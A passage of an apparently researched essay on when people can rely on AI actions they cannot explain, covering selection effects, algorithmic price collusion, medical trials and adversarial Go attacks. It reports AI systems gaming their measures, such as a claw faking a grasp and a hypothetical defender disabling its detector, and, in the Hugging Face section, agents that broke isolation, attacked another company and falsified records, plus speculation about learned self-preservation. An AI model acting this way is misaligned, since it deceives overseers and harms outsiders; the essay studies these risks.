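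These results suggest that a firm would gain few customers by advertising explanations if a rival could advertise better results. But they are based on what people said about imagined systems. Participants also had to take the accuracy figures as given, whereas real customers would have to decide whether to believe the firm's claims. And for tables of data such as loan records, Rudin's work suggests that people often wouldn't have to choose between accuracy and explanations.

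### Reluctance to rely on machines

People can also reject a machine's advice when its record is better than their own. In experiments published in 2015 by the psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues, participants who had seen an algorithm make forecasting mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. An officer or manager might abandon an opaque system after one conspicuous failure, wisely or not.

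Adoption can be slow even where managers push for it. The company that He and colleagues studied paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. Yet 113 of the 564 developers they followed for at least three months never used either of the two main tools. The company took ten months to approach its target. In older parts of its code, starting to use AI raised output by only about 12%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

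In surveys that He and colleagues cite, more than 70% of developers said in 2026 that they used AI daily, and a 2025 Google report put adoption at 90%. These figures are weak evidence about opaque decisions because they include both developers who ask AI for a ten-line function and read it and those who merge thousands of lines unread. It is also easier to rely on results in software than in many other industries, which lack features such as automatic tests and the ability to undo a change.

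Some industries have kept simple models. US lenders, for example, still widely use scorecards, which add up points for things like a history of paying on time. Rejected applicants have a legal right to the main reasons, so a lender that used an opaque model would still have to work them out. This shows that firms can go without opaque decisions for a long time, and suggests that rules, as well as preferences, help keep them from switching to opaque models.

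### How much of this is due to competition?

High-frequency trading is the strongest case for blaming competition when firms act on decisions they cannot explain. Firms profit by trading before others do, and they need to trade in thousandths of a second only because their competitors are that fast. A firm that stopped to check each trade would lose the profit from it.

The evidence is weaker for software. The chief technology officer in the study by He and colleagues told staff to double their output. He and colleagues also mention that Shopify expects all its staff to use AI well, and that Coinbase fired engineers for not using it. These employers may well have feared falling behind their rivals, but they would also have wanted more work from the same number of people. He and colleagues did not study why the company set its target. They found that output barely changed when the target was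 announced. Most of the gain came as individual developers used the AI tools more, which suggests that they kept using the tools partly because the tools were useful.

Sumner explains the Bun port without mentioning competitors. He wanted to stop fixing the same kinds of bug, and could not justify a year without new features or security fixes. At Anthropic's public prices, the AI work would have cost about $165,000. If each of the three engineers cost $200,000 a year, doing it by hand would have cost $600,000. Even a company with no rivals would find that saving attractive, and might also value getting the program eleven months sooner, although competition could make waiting more harmful.

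Reviewers also gave each line of code less attention in public software projects, including some that release their code for free. Many of these projects belong to companies that compete in AI, so they don't provide a clean comparison. But the simplest explanation for the thinner review is that AI reduced the effort of writing code much more than the effort of reading it.

In 2022, half of the AI start-ups in a European survey cited by Tran expected the EU's AI law to slow innovation, and 16% said they were considering stopping AI development or moving abroad. These answers fit the idea that firms fear the cost of rules their rivals can avoid, but firms also have a reason to give such answers while a law is being negotiated.

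Competition can even encourage companies to understand their AI systems. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI companies have their own reasons to avoid losing track of how their systems work. A company that can't find the cause of a failure may lose customers to one that can. They still expect competition to weaken voluntary checks over time, and think outside requirements would be the strongest protection.

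These studies show that people already accept a great deal of AI work without reading it, but cost, convenience and instructions from management could account for much of this. None of the studies measures the effect of competition. To do that, researchers would need to compare similar firms that have the same tools but different numbers of rivals. If firms with more rivals reviewed less of the AI work they accepted, competition would be a likely cause. Rivalry is a more obvious motive for armed forces, but there is too little public evidence to say how often commanders follow advice they can't understand.

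## How could something dangerous get through when actions are chosen by results?

People who accept AI work without understanding it depend on measured results to catch problems. This works when a problem makes the results worse. If a bridge design fails a load test, engineers can reject it without knowing why it failed. Harm gets through when it doesn't lower the score. The harm may be unrelated to what the test measures, or it may be what produces the good score. A system might also deliberately hide harm where it expects the test to miss it.

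### What selection does to 10,000 proposals

Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 (1%) contain something harmful. A firm tests them all and keeps those that score above a pass mark. The table shows what the firm keeps under four invented assumptions.

| Effect of the harm on the score | Clean proposals that pass | Harmful proposals that pass | Harmful share of those that pass |
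|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it | 2%, or 198 | 0.2%, or 0.2 on average | 0.1% |
| None | 2%, or 198 | 2%, or 2 | 1% |
| Raises it | 2%, or 198 | 20%, or 20 | 9% |
| Raises it, and the pass mark is higher | 0.1%, or about 10 | 5%, or 5 | 34% |

Choosing by results often works because selection removes most of the harm that lowers the score. But it does not filter out harm that has no effect on the score, so the firm ends up with the same 1% that it started with. Some of the faults in the Bun port were of this kind. For example, the limit on long file names did not affect the new code's test results, so the tests could not detect it.

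When causing harm raises a proposal's score, choosing by score increases the share of harmful proposals. The firm starts with 1 harmful proposal for every 99 clean ones. If harmful proposals pass ten times as often, it ends up with 10 for every 99 clean ones, or 20 out of 218 proposals. With the higher pass mark, they pass 50 times as often and make up about a third of the proposals that pass.

The higher pass mark lets through fewer harmful proposals in total, 5 instead of 20, so a firm that needs only a few actions may do less harm overall by using it. But a firm that still wants 218 actions would have to test about 146,000 proposals, and about 73 of the 218 would be harmful.

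Harmful proposals can become more concentrated near the top for the same reason that very tall people are mostly men. Men are only somewhat taller than women on average, but the higher the cut-off, the larger the share of men above it. Few clean proposals are good enough to get a very high score, but whatever makes a proposal harmful can also help raise its score. The effect depends on how the scores are spread out. If harmful proposals passed ten times as often as clean ones at every pass mark, their share of the proposals that passed would stay at 9% however strict the firm was.

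Small advantages also build up when selection is repeated, as when the Princeton group kept its best chip layouts, altered them and tested the new versions. If harmful proposals are twice as likely as harmless ones to survive each round, and new versions inherit the harm, a harmful share of 1% grows to 24% after five rounds and 91% after ten.

Competitive pressure makes this worse, because a firm that takes the highest-scoring 2% of proposals may lose business to one that searches further and takes the top 0.1%. In most real uses, though, nobody knows what share of the proposals is harmful or how harm affects the score, so the table shows what could happen rather than how often it does.

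### The claw and the network

A well-known 2017 experiment shows how harmful behaviour can raise an AI system's score, though in this case it did no damage. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI systems on tasks that people can judge but can't easily demonstrate, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. People rated the system's attempts, and training favoured behaviour that earned good ratings. In one task, a simulated robot claw was supposed to grasp a ball. The system instead learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

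The measured result was a person's opinion of a picture. The system could earn a good rating by grasping the ball, which was difficult, or by covering the right part of the picture, which was easier. Once some attempts happened to look like a grasp and got good ratings, training made similar attempts more common, so the system didn't need to intend to deceive anyone.

In related experiments, a second network learned to predict people's ratings, so people didn't have to watch every attempt. This worked well while people kept supplying new ratings. When they stopped, the systems eventually found undesirable behaviour that the second network still rated highly. Longer training against a fixed measure gives a system more chances to find behaviour that the measure wrongly rates highly.

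Christiano's example of a system that defends a computer network has the same structure but higher stakes. The system can earn its reward by stopping attacks or by disabling whatever would reveal them.

Suppose the network suffers ten attacks a month and its detector notices eight of them. A measure that stops half of the attacks should reduce alarms from eight to four. Disabling the detector reduces alarms to zero, although all ten attacks now succeed. An owner who judges by alarms will prefer the second action, and the harder he pushes for fewer alarms, the more likely he is to get that action. Christiano pointed out that a similar problem could arise when someone asks a system to make him rich, since it might be easier for the system to convince him that he has money than to earn it.

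Results could still expose the problem eventually. Stolen data might turn up for sale, or customers might report fraud, and neither sign depends on the detector. The owner is misled only while he relies on a measurement that the action can change. The harm depends on what the attackers can do before he finds out.

Training found the claw's position by trial and error, but the network Christiano imagines can predict what the owner will conclude and chooses its action accordingly. The network has information about the action that the owner doesn't have, and informed oversight is supposed to close that gap.

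### Pricing programs that learned not to compete

Many firms already let software set their prices, and they judge it mainly by profit. Profit rises if the software forecasts demand better or wastes less stock, but it also rises if customers pay more because sellers have stopped undercutting each other. A firm can't tell from the profit figure alone why its profit rose.

Sellers can keep prices high without an agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. Each seller could win customers by cutting its price but doesn't, because it expects its rivals to respond with cuts that would leave all the sellers worse off. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so tacit collusion is hard to prosecute.

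In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether simple learning programs would arrive at such behaviour by themselves. In their basic experiment, two programs sell competing products in a simulated market. Each picks one of 15 prices every period and remembers only the two prices from the period before. There are 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 choices after each, so each program keeps a table of 3,375 numbers. Each number, called Q, estimates the total profit from charging a certain price after a certain pair of previous prices.

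The programs use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. After each period, a program updates the number for the price it has just charged:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this period + δ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α controls how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ, which the researchers set to 0.95, is the weight on future profit. The programs choose prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest Q. They start with no information about the market, can't communicate, and have no instruction to cooperate.

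Calvano and colleagues compared the resulting profits with two benchmarks. One is the profit π<sub>N</sub> that each firm would earn under ordinary competition, where each sets the best price for today given what the other charges. The other is the profit π<sub>M</sub> that each would earn if a monopolist set both prices. Their measure is

Δ = (π − π<sub>N</sub>) ÷ (π<sub>M</sub> − π<sub>N</sub>)

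where π is the average profit per firm once the programs have settled down. If competition would give each firm 20 and monopoly 30, a firm that earns 28 has a Δ of 0.8. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of settings for learning and experimenting, with 1,000 sessions for each experiment. The average Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9 throughout.

High profits alone wouldn't prove collusion, since two programs might charge too much only because they had failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore looked at how the programs responded to price cuts. When one cut its price, the other punished it with lower prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to their earlier prices. Each program's behaviour was also close to the best available response to the other's.

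Another check was to give future profits less weight in the programs' decisions, which weakens any threat of later punishment. When δ fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the average Δ fell from over 0.8 to 0.16. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't punish rivals, also made only modest extra profits. Collusion weakened as the number of firms grew, but was still substantial with three or four.

The programs learned slowly. With middling settings, it took 850,000 periods on average before their behavior stabilized. That would be 97 years for a shop that changed its prices once an hour, although the programs began raising their prices much earlier. Calvano and colleagues presented the result as showing that collusion can arise this way, and left open how quickly it would happen in practice.

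### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in a real market. AI software for setting petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. German rules make petrol prices public, which gave the researchers detailed data and makes it easy for pricing software to track rivals' prices.

Stations don't announce that they have adopted the software, so the team inferred it from changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the team, describe the method in a shorter article, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team looked for abrupt changes in four things: how many times a day a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how its prices reacted to the cost of crude oil and to local weather. If at least two of these changed most sharply within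 the same four weeks, the team counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopted the software may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their profits. For example, a manager might have bought it because a competitor was about to close. The team therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of whether headquarters was encouraging it, because headquarters' decisions should depend less on conditions around any one station. By this method, adoption raised margins (a station's price minus its costs) by roughly 15%. The estimate could still be wrong if a brand changed something else about its stations at the same time.

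If the extra margin came only from the software helping stations respond to customers' habits, stations with no local competitors should have benefited too. Clark and Ershov report a much stronger effect at stations with competitors. In an earlier draft from 2020, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at those stations.

The results from the smallest markets are even more suggestive. Assad and colleagues found in the 2020 version that margins in two-station markets didn't change if only one station adopted but rose by 28% if both did. In their later analysis of markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where every station had adopted than where none had. On a margin of 10 cents a litre, that would be almost 4 cents more per litre.

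Where every station had adopted the software, each became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to respond to a price increase. This resembles the punishments that the simulated programs learned, but it could also be ordinary price-matching. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any of the software firms or petrol brands broke competition law.

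The firms may have ended up with tacit collusion without anyone wanting it, because they selected programs for profit. According to Clark and Ershov, software developers say that most customers let the programs run without human intervention. A station owner sees that margins are up and keeps the program, and the drivers' loss does not appear in the owner's accounts.

The effect on outsiders is the same as in the game with two firms and opaque actions. But in that game both firms lost a little by using opaque actions, so they had some reason to agree to stop. If the petrol study is right, stations that all adopt the software are jointly better off at their customers' expense, so they have no such reason.

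### Pricing by language model

A firm that uses a language model doesn't have to wait 850,000 periods, because the model has already learned a great deal from text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two copies of GPT-4 in nearly the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each copy received up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, and left notes on its plans for the next period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. Nothing it received suggested that it should cooperate or avoid price wars, or indicated that its competitor was a computer.

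The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times for 300 periods. One version repeated that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to consider risky or aggressive strategies and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually means selling more. Over the last 50 periods, both versions produced prices above the competitive level. Prices were much higher with the version that stressed only profit, and total profits came close to those of a monopoly.

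Neither version looks sinister. A manager who read the one that stressed profit would probably approve it. If two competing firms each tried both versions and kept the more profitable one, both would end up with the version that produced higher prices. However, both sellers had the same instructions in each run, so the comparison doesn't show which version would earn a firm more if only that firm changed its instructions.

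Fish and colleagues also tried to find out why the models kept prices high. The models' notes contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. But a model might write one thing and act for other reasons. To test whether the notes affected the prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. It chose substantially higher prices than it had with its original notes.

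The researchers could partly explain the models' behaviour, but only through an experiment that a shop would have no reason to run. They describe language models as black boxes whose "intentions" are largely uninterpretable, even to their developers. Their later tests with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, gave similar results. They mention that several airlines and a large Chinese second-hand marketplace have begun to use generative AI for pricing, though this doesn't show that those companies' prices are collusive.

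*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports a similar result from another simulation. Language models chose how much of several goods to produce, and they divided the market among themselves instead of competing across all of it.

Selection for profit doesn't always end like this. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a harsher market, in which the sellers' products are identical and every customer buys the cheapest. They first paired seven standard learning programs, none of them language models, with each other and with themselves. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings that didn't include a method called UCB ended near the competitive price. UCB tries the options that look most promising given how little data it has, and two copies of it kept prices close to the maximum.

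The language models priced differently depending on how the researchers set them up. Models that saw the full price history and chose a new price every period kept prices high when they played each other. In another setup, a model saw only a summary of its own results and, every 25 periods, chose the probabilities the program used to draw its prices. When two models set up this way played each other, their prices moved towards the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues conclude that a regulator who inspects only the model and its instructions could miss what determines the outcome.

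They also found that language models could earn more than slower learning programs by undercutting them. Customers would welcome the lower prices, but a firm that looked only at its profits would be just as pleased with the arrangement that kept prices high.

The simulations show that programs can learn to keep prices high without being told to, and the petrol study suggests that something similar has happened in a real market. The programs didn't have to hide anything for this to happen. Anyone could see the high prices, but the profit figure didn't show why they were high or who paid them.

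### What OpenAI's agents were after

The remaining possibility is that a system deliberately puts something harmful where the measurement won't record it. The 1% in the table doesn't apply in this case, because the amount of harm depends on what the system is trying to do. An extra check may also be less useful than usual, because a system that knows about the check can take it into account. The fault in the Bun port had no way of responding to a check, so a check on file names would have caught it.

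Some of this has happened. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. Agents it had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three people from outside the company examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Two were staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third was a researcher from Redwood Research.

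According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. A mistake in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, so those agents could not pass honestly. They looked for a general way to get a passing score, and joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

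The agents also tried to falsify their work records. METR found false entries, all on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, and wanted the records to pass. As METR understands it, the scorer made no such check. Expecting scrutiny gave these agents a reason to hide their cheating but did not stop them from cheating.

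This is evidence of deliberate concealment, but METR's investigation had limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The dataset missed a small part of the activity. Conclusions about motives rest largely on what the agents under investigation wrote while reasoning, which may not include everything that influenced them. The test was also about hacking, so it called for the skills that those agents misused. A system that advises a bank on loans may have neither the opportunity nor the tendency to act this way.

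As far as METR could tell, the agents were trying to pass the test. A system might also have a harmful aim of its own, unconnected with any score, and hide steps towards it inside plans that otherwise work well, but this is conjecture. For example, a factory design might meet every target and also contain something that served the system's purposes years later. The Hugging Face incident makes part of this more plausible, because it shows that agents can recognise a limit, cross it and try to cover their tracks. It provides no evidence that they wanted anything beyond passing the test.

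### Would more training remove a harmful aim?

Dai's objection to the idea of a system with a hidden harmful goal is a good reason to doubt the conjecture. An aim unrelated to the score should put a system at a disadvantage. Whenever the system gives up a little performance to pursue that aim, it scores lower than a similar system without it, and training favours the higher score.

The reply was that reinforcement learning doesn't reliably find the best possible system. One reason is that a harmful aim can have very little effect on the average score. Suppose a system gives up 10 points to pursue a harmful aim once in every 1,000 tasks. Its average score falls by only 0.01 points. If scores on ordinary tasks vary by several points for other reasons, training gets only a faint signal to remove the aim. If the chance to pursue the aim never comes up in training, it doesn't lower the score,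 and training gets no signal to remove it.

Training can also produce an unwanted aim because the aim is useful. If a system is rewarded for following instructions in a simulated world full of traps that would disable it, it will learn to avoid the traps, since a disabled system can't finish its task. It might avoid them only to finish the task, or it might have come to value its own survival. Both versions behave the same way and earn nearly the same reward, so the score is little help in choosing between them. The difference would show only when someone told the system to do something that would disable it.

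A partial remedy is for the trainers to sometimes order the system to walk into a trap and reward it for obeying, so that a system pursuing survival for its own sake earns less reward. This works for an unwanted aim that somebody has thought of, but when systems learn from many kinds of tasks, it is hard to list in advance all the aims that happen to go along with a good score.

Dai's objection is therefore weaker the less often an aim lowers the system's score during training. It does not apply to harmful behavior that raises the score, which more training would strengthen, as Dai himself feared.

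We can't yet tell from the Hugging Face incident whether training encouraged or discouraged the misbehaviour of OpenAI's agents. METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its cause.

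## When is a record of good results reason enough to rely on an unexplained action?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century and still aren't sure how it works. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks doctors are right to rely on such treatments and should judge AI systems the same way. In his view, if careful tests show that a system diagnoses a disease more accurately than the alternatives, doctors should use it even if nobody can explain its answers.

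### The case from medicine

London's argument starts from how little doctors know about causes. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they have fairly complete models of loads and materials, but doctors have no comparable models for most diseases. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there, even though researchers usually had a theory of why they should work.

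Treatments based on a plausible theory can also harm people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Researchers also gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because these people developed cancer and died more often than the comparison group. An overseer who asked only for a good explanation could have approved both treatments.

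London also doubts that an experienced doctor's decisions are much easier to explain than a neural network's. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses relies on associations that she may be unable to state. She can give a reason afterwards, but many reasons would fit the same decision. Accuracy also saves lives. If an opaque system detects 95 of every 100 tumours and an interpretable one detects 90, a hospital that insists on the interpretable one misses five more tumours in every 100. Hatherley defends interpretability in medicine against the charge that such a preference is a "lethal prejudice".

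Other critics accept much of London's picture. *“Just” accuracy?* agrees that doctors often can't say why a treatment works, but argues that fairness requires explanations when a system helps decide who gets scarce care. A patient who is refused a kidney may be owed a reason even if the system is accurate. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors who work with AI more accurate. London could accept that argument, since it judges explanations by their results.

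The two sides differ more sharply over a system that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, which was correct because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the ratings to decide who could go home would have put these patients in great danger. Some researchers concluded that doctors need models they can read and correct. London answers that the system accurately predicted deaths under the usual care, so people should use it only for that and test it again before using it for anything else.

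He is right that the prediction was not a mistake. But somebody has to notice that sending patients home is a new use. A doctor who reads in a model that asthma lowers the risk of death will probably ask why. A trial of the new use would also reveal the problem, but only after harming some patients.

### What makes a trial worth trusting

London asks for more than a run of successes. He wants regulators to approve each system for particular tasks, after developers have tested it on data from several places and compared it with ordinary care in trials. He also wants hospitals to keep checking it after approval.

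The best trials assign patients to treatments at random, because otherwise a useless drug can look effective. Suppose doctors give such a drug mostly to people who are mildly ill. Of 1,000 patients who take it, 900 are mild cases with a 2% risk of death and 100 are severe cases with a 20% risk, so about 38 die. Of 1,000 patients who don't take it, half are severe cases, so about 110 die. The drug seems to prevent about two thirds of deaths. A company that follows an AI system's advice mainly in easy cases can overestimate that advice in the same way.

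Researchers must also decide which outcomes to record. A trial that counts only cured headaches will not reveal liver damage, so they need to consider possible harms when choosing what to record. They then have to follow patients long enough for those harms to appear.

Another advantage of drug trials is that a pill has the same effect on the body whether or not anyone is studying it. Volkswagen, by contrast, sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. AI systems can also respond to signs that someone is testing them, and OpenAI's agents falsified records because they expected a check.

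A drug trial also tests one treatment thousands of times, whereas an AI adviser may propose something new each time. The adviser's record then shows how reliable it has been, but is not direct evidence about today's proposal. The record is reason enough to rely on the proposal if today's problem is like the earlier ones, but it is much weaker evidence if the proposal is surprising. The commander's system, for example, is usually right but often wrong when it departs from the manual.

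### What the rofecoxib trials missed

A large randomised trial can measure a drug's benefit correctly and still leave doctors with a false impression of the drug, as happened with rofecoxib, a painkiller that the drug company Merck sold as Vioxx. Older drugs such as naproxen block two related enzymes. Blocking one reduces pain and inflammation, but blocking the other harms the stomach. Rofecoxib mainly blocks the first, so researchers hoped it would cause fewer ulcers.

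In 2000, Bombardier, Laine and colleagues published the main test of this idea in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*. They randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to one drug or the other and followed them for a median of nine months. The drugs relieved arthritis about equally well. Each year, ulcers, bleeding and similar problems occurred 4.5 times per 100 patients on naproxen and 2.1 times per 100 on rofecoxib. The trial was designed to measure this difference, and there is little reason to doubt the result.

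Patients on rofecoxib also had more heart attacks. The article presented this as a lower rate among patients on naproxen, and the usual explanation was that naproxen protects the heart. Five years later, the journal's editors reported in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that the article had left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. With these included, there were 20 on rofecoxib and four on naproxen. The editors said that at least two of the article's authors had known about the missing cases more than four months before it appeared. The authors who did not work for Merck later explained that the trial had counted stomach problems until 9 March 2000 but heart attacks only until 10 February.

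On the corrected figures, 1,000 patients who took rofecoxib instead of naproxen for a year would have had about 24 fewer stomach problems, including eight fewer severe ones, and about six more heart attacks. The trial used twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, so ordinary patients may have faced less risk. Some might still have chosen the drug, but they would have wanted to know about the heart attacks.

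A protective effect of naproxen on the heart could not explain the difference. For rofecoxib to be harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, and later research suggested a reduction of about 14%. A 2004 analysis that pooled the rofecoxib trials showed that the danger had been visible for years. By the end of 2000, the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, enough to show that rofecoxib roughly doubled the risk, although the data were also consistent with a risk only 20% higher or more than four times as high.

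Trial results also seem to have depended on who counted the heart problems. In trials where an outside committee reviewed them, patients on rofecoxib had almost four times as many heart attacks as the comparison groups. The other trials showed no increase. Psaty (2008) describes how Merck's reporting of deaths in the drug's trials, which covered patients while they were on treatment, made any risk of death look smaller.

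Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after a trial testing whether it prevented bowel growths. According to NEJM, 3.6% of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting problem within three years, compared with 2.0% on placebo. The difference became apparent only in the second half of the trial. By then, about 80 million people had taken the drug. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* multiplies the difference by that number and gets a possible 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes. This is probably too high, because many people must have taken the drug for much less than three years, but even a tenth of it would be an enormous harm.

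London could cite rofecoxib as support, since a convenient explanation made bad results look harmless and better measurement exposed the problem. But people knew to look at the heart because they understood something about how the drug worked. Bombardier and colleagues explain that older painkillers make blood less likely to clot and drugs like rofecoxib do not, so the trial recorded heart problems for later analysis. An overseer who doesn't know why an action works has little idea which harms to measure.

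### What a clean record proves

Rofecoxib's record contained failures that people explained away. A record with no failures is better evidence, but it proves less than one might think.

Let p be the chance that an action fails on any one occasion. If the occasions are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often set an upper limit on p at the value that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

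(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 such trials. The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the record can't show that.

The same arithmetic helps explain why drugs can pass their trials and later harm patients. If 4,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, it could still affect about one in 1,300. About 4% of new drugs are withdrawn because of serious harms that earlier trials did not detect. Harms that also occur without the drug are harder to find. If one or two people in 1,000 have a heart attack in a normal year, a drug that doubles the risk adds only one or two cases per 1,000 patients, and a small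 trial can't distinguish that from chance.

The limit of 3/n holds only if the trials resemble later use. Suppose 10% of a system's real cases are of a kind that its trials never included. Even with a perfect record, the system could fail in every one of those cases, and its true failure rate would then be 10%, however many trials it had passed.

Delayed harm causes a similar problem. If a drug starts to cause harm only after 18 months, a trial that follows patients for nine months will not detect it, no matter how many patients it enrolls.

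The method can fail completely if a system behaves differently under test. A system might detect 999 tests out of 1,000 and behave perfectly in those. Only three of 3,000 tests would then show how it normally behaves. If it passed those three as well, the exact formula would give an upper limit of 63% on its normal failure rate (the approximation 3/n is too rough for so few tests). The firm would think it had ruled out failure rates above 1 in 1,000, but the system could be failing more than half the time.

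A good record is also weaker evidence when the system was chosen from many candidates. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. If a firm tests 100 such systems, about five will have perfect records by luck, and the firm will pick one of those. It can correct for this by testing the chosen system again on new cases. This problem is separate from the danger that selection favours actions whose harm raises their score.

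Finally, the record has to be complete. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes an early trial of a drug for irregular heartbeats in which nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo. The trial was never published, so even a doctor who read every published study could not have taken it into account. Drugs of that class probably went on to cause about 50,000 early deaths a year in the United States in the 1980s.

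### Weak players who beat the best Go programs

Go programs have some of the longest winning records of any AI systems, and under the rules it is always clear who has won. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to beat one of the strongest programs almost every time.

Researchers trained other programs to beat KataGo, the open-source Go program. These attackers won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human. They won by steering the game into situations where KataGo made serious blunders, even though they did not play Go well by ordinary standards. In the best-known form of the attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones, and the attacker slowly surrounds the ring while KataGo still treats it as safe.

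The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training. Go experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues found that the basic weakness remained in versions of KataGo that had trained against such attacks. In a follow-up, some of the same researchers tried several defences, including repeated rounds of this training and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none reliably stopped newly trained attackers.

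KataGo earned its earlier record by beating strong opponents who were trying to play good Go and almost never produced the situations that confuse it. Suppose such a situation arises by chance in one game in a million. A thousand wins in a row would not reveal it, and it would hardly matter to ordinary players. But an opponent who knows about it can produce it in every game. The failure rate depends partly on who chooses the situations, so a good record against one kind of opponent does not rule out frequent failures against another.

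The attack also worked against other programs, so if someone had used another strong program to check KataGo's judgement, the second program could have had the same weakness. Two systems provide independent checks only if they tend to fail in different situations.

People can still reasonably learn from KataGo. A student who uses it to review her games faces no attacker, and a mistake would do her little harm.

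### A test for relying on results

The 3/n limit gives a rough way to decide how long a record needs to be. Let B be the benefit of using the opaque action once instead of the best action that people can explain, and let H be the harm if it fails. After n clean trials, the expected harm per use could be as high as 3H/n. The benefit exceeds this if

n > 3H ÷ B

If a failure would do 1,000 times as much harm as one use does good, the overseer should want at least 3,000 trials without a failure. The record has to be much longer if an explained alternative is almost as good, because the unexplained action then adds little benefit. For example, a hospital that has an interpretable model should demand a great deal of evidence before switching to an unexplained one that performs only slightly better.

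The formula also shows how competitive pressure can lower the standard. A firm that counts only its own losses and bears only an eighth of the harm, as each firm does in the two-firm game, will accept a record one eighth as long as the public should want. If the firm would also lose customers to a rival by refusing the action, B rises and the firm will accept an even shorter record.

A single formula based on averages is a poor guide to harms that nobody could recover from, and it works only if the record is honest and relevant. An overseer should therefore ask five questions before relying on results. Can people undo the action or stop it in time? How much harm could one failure do? How often have people tried the action, and how often will they repeat it? Does someone with no stake in the answer measure the results, in a way that the action can't influence? Could anyone benefit from making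 the action fail?

| | Go move | Drug | Trading rule | One-off military plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo or stop it? | Not the move, but they can play another game | They can stop taking it, but some injuries are permanent | They can switch it off, perhaps too late | No |
| Harm from one failure | A lost game | Illness or death for one patient | Anything from a small loss to bankruptcy | Many deaths, perhaps a lost war |
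| Repetition | Thousands of test games | Thousands of trial patients, then perhaps millions of users | Thousands of trades, often in similar conditions | None |
| Independence of the measure | High, because the rules decide who won | Depends on who runs and reports the trial | Profit is hard to fake but leaves out harm to others | Low, because nobody sees how other plans would have gone |
| Chance of an adversary | High if an opponent can study the program | Low for the drug itself, but its maker gains from good results | High, because other traders profit from predictable behaviour | Certain |

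A record of good results is usually reason enough to rely on an unexplained Go move. But a player who had bet a fortune on KataGo would need more than its winning record if the opponent knew the attack against it.

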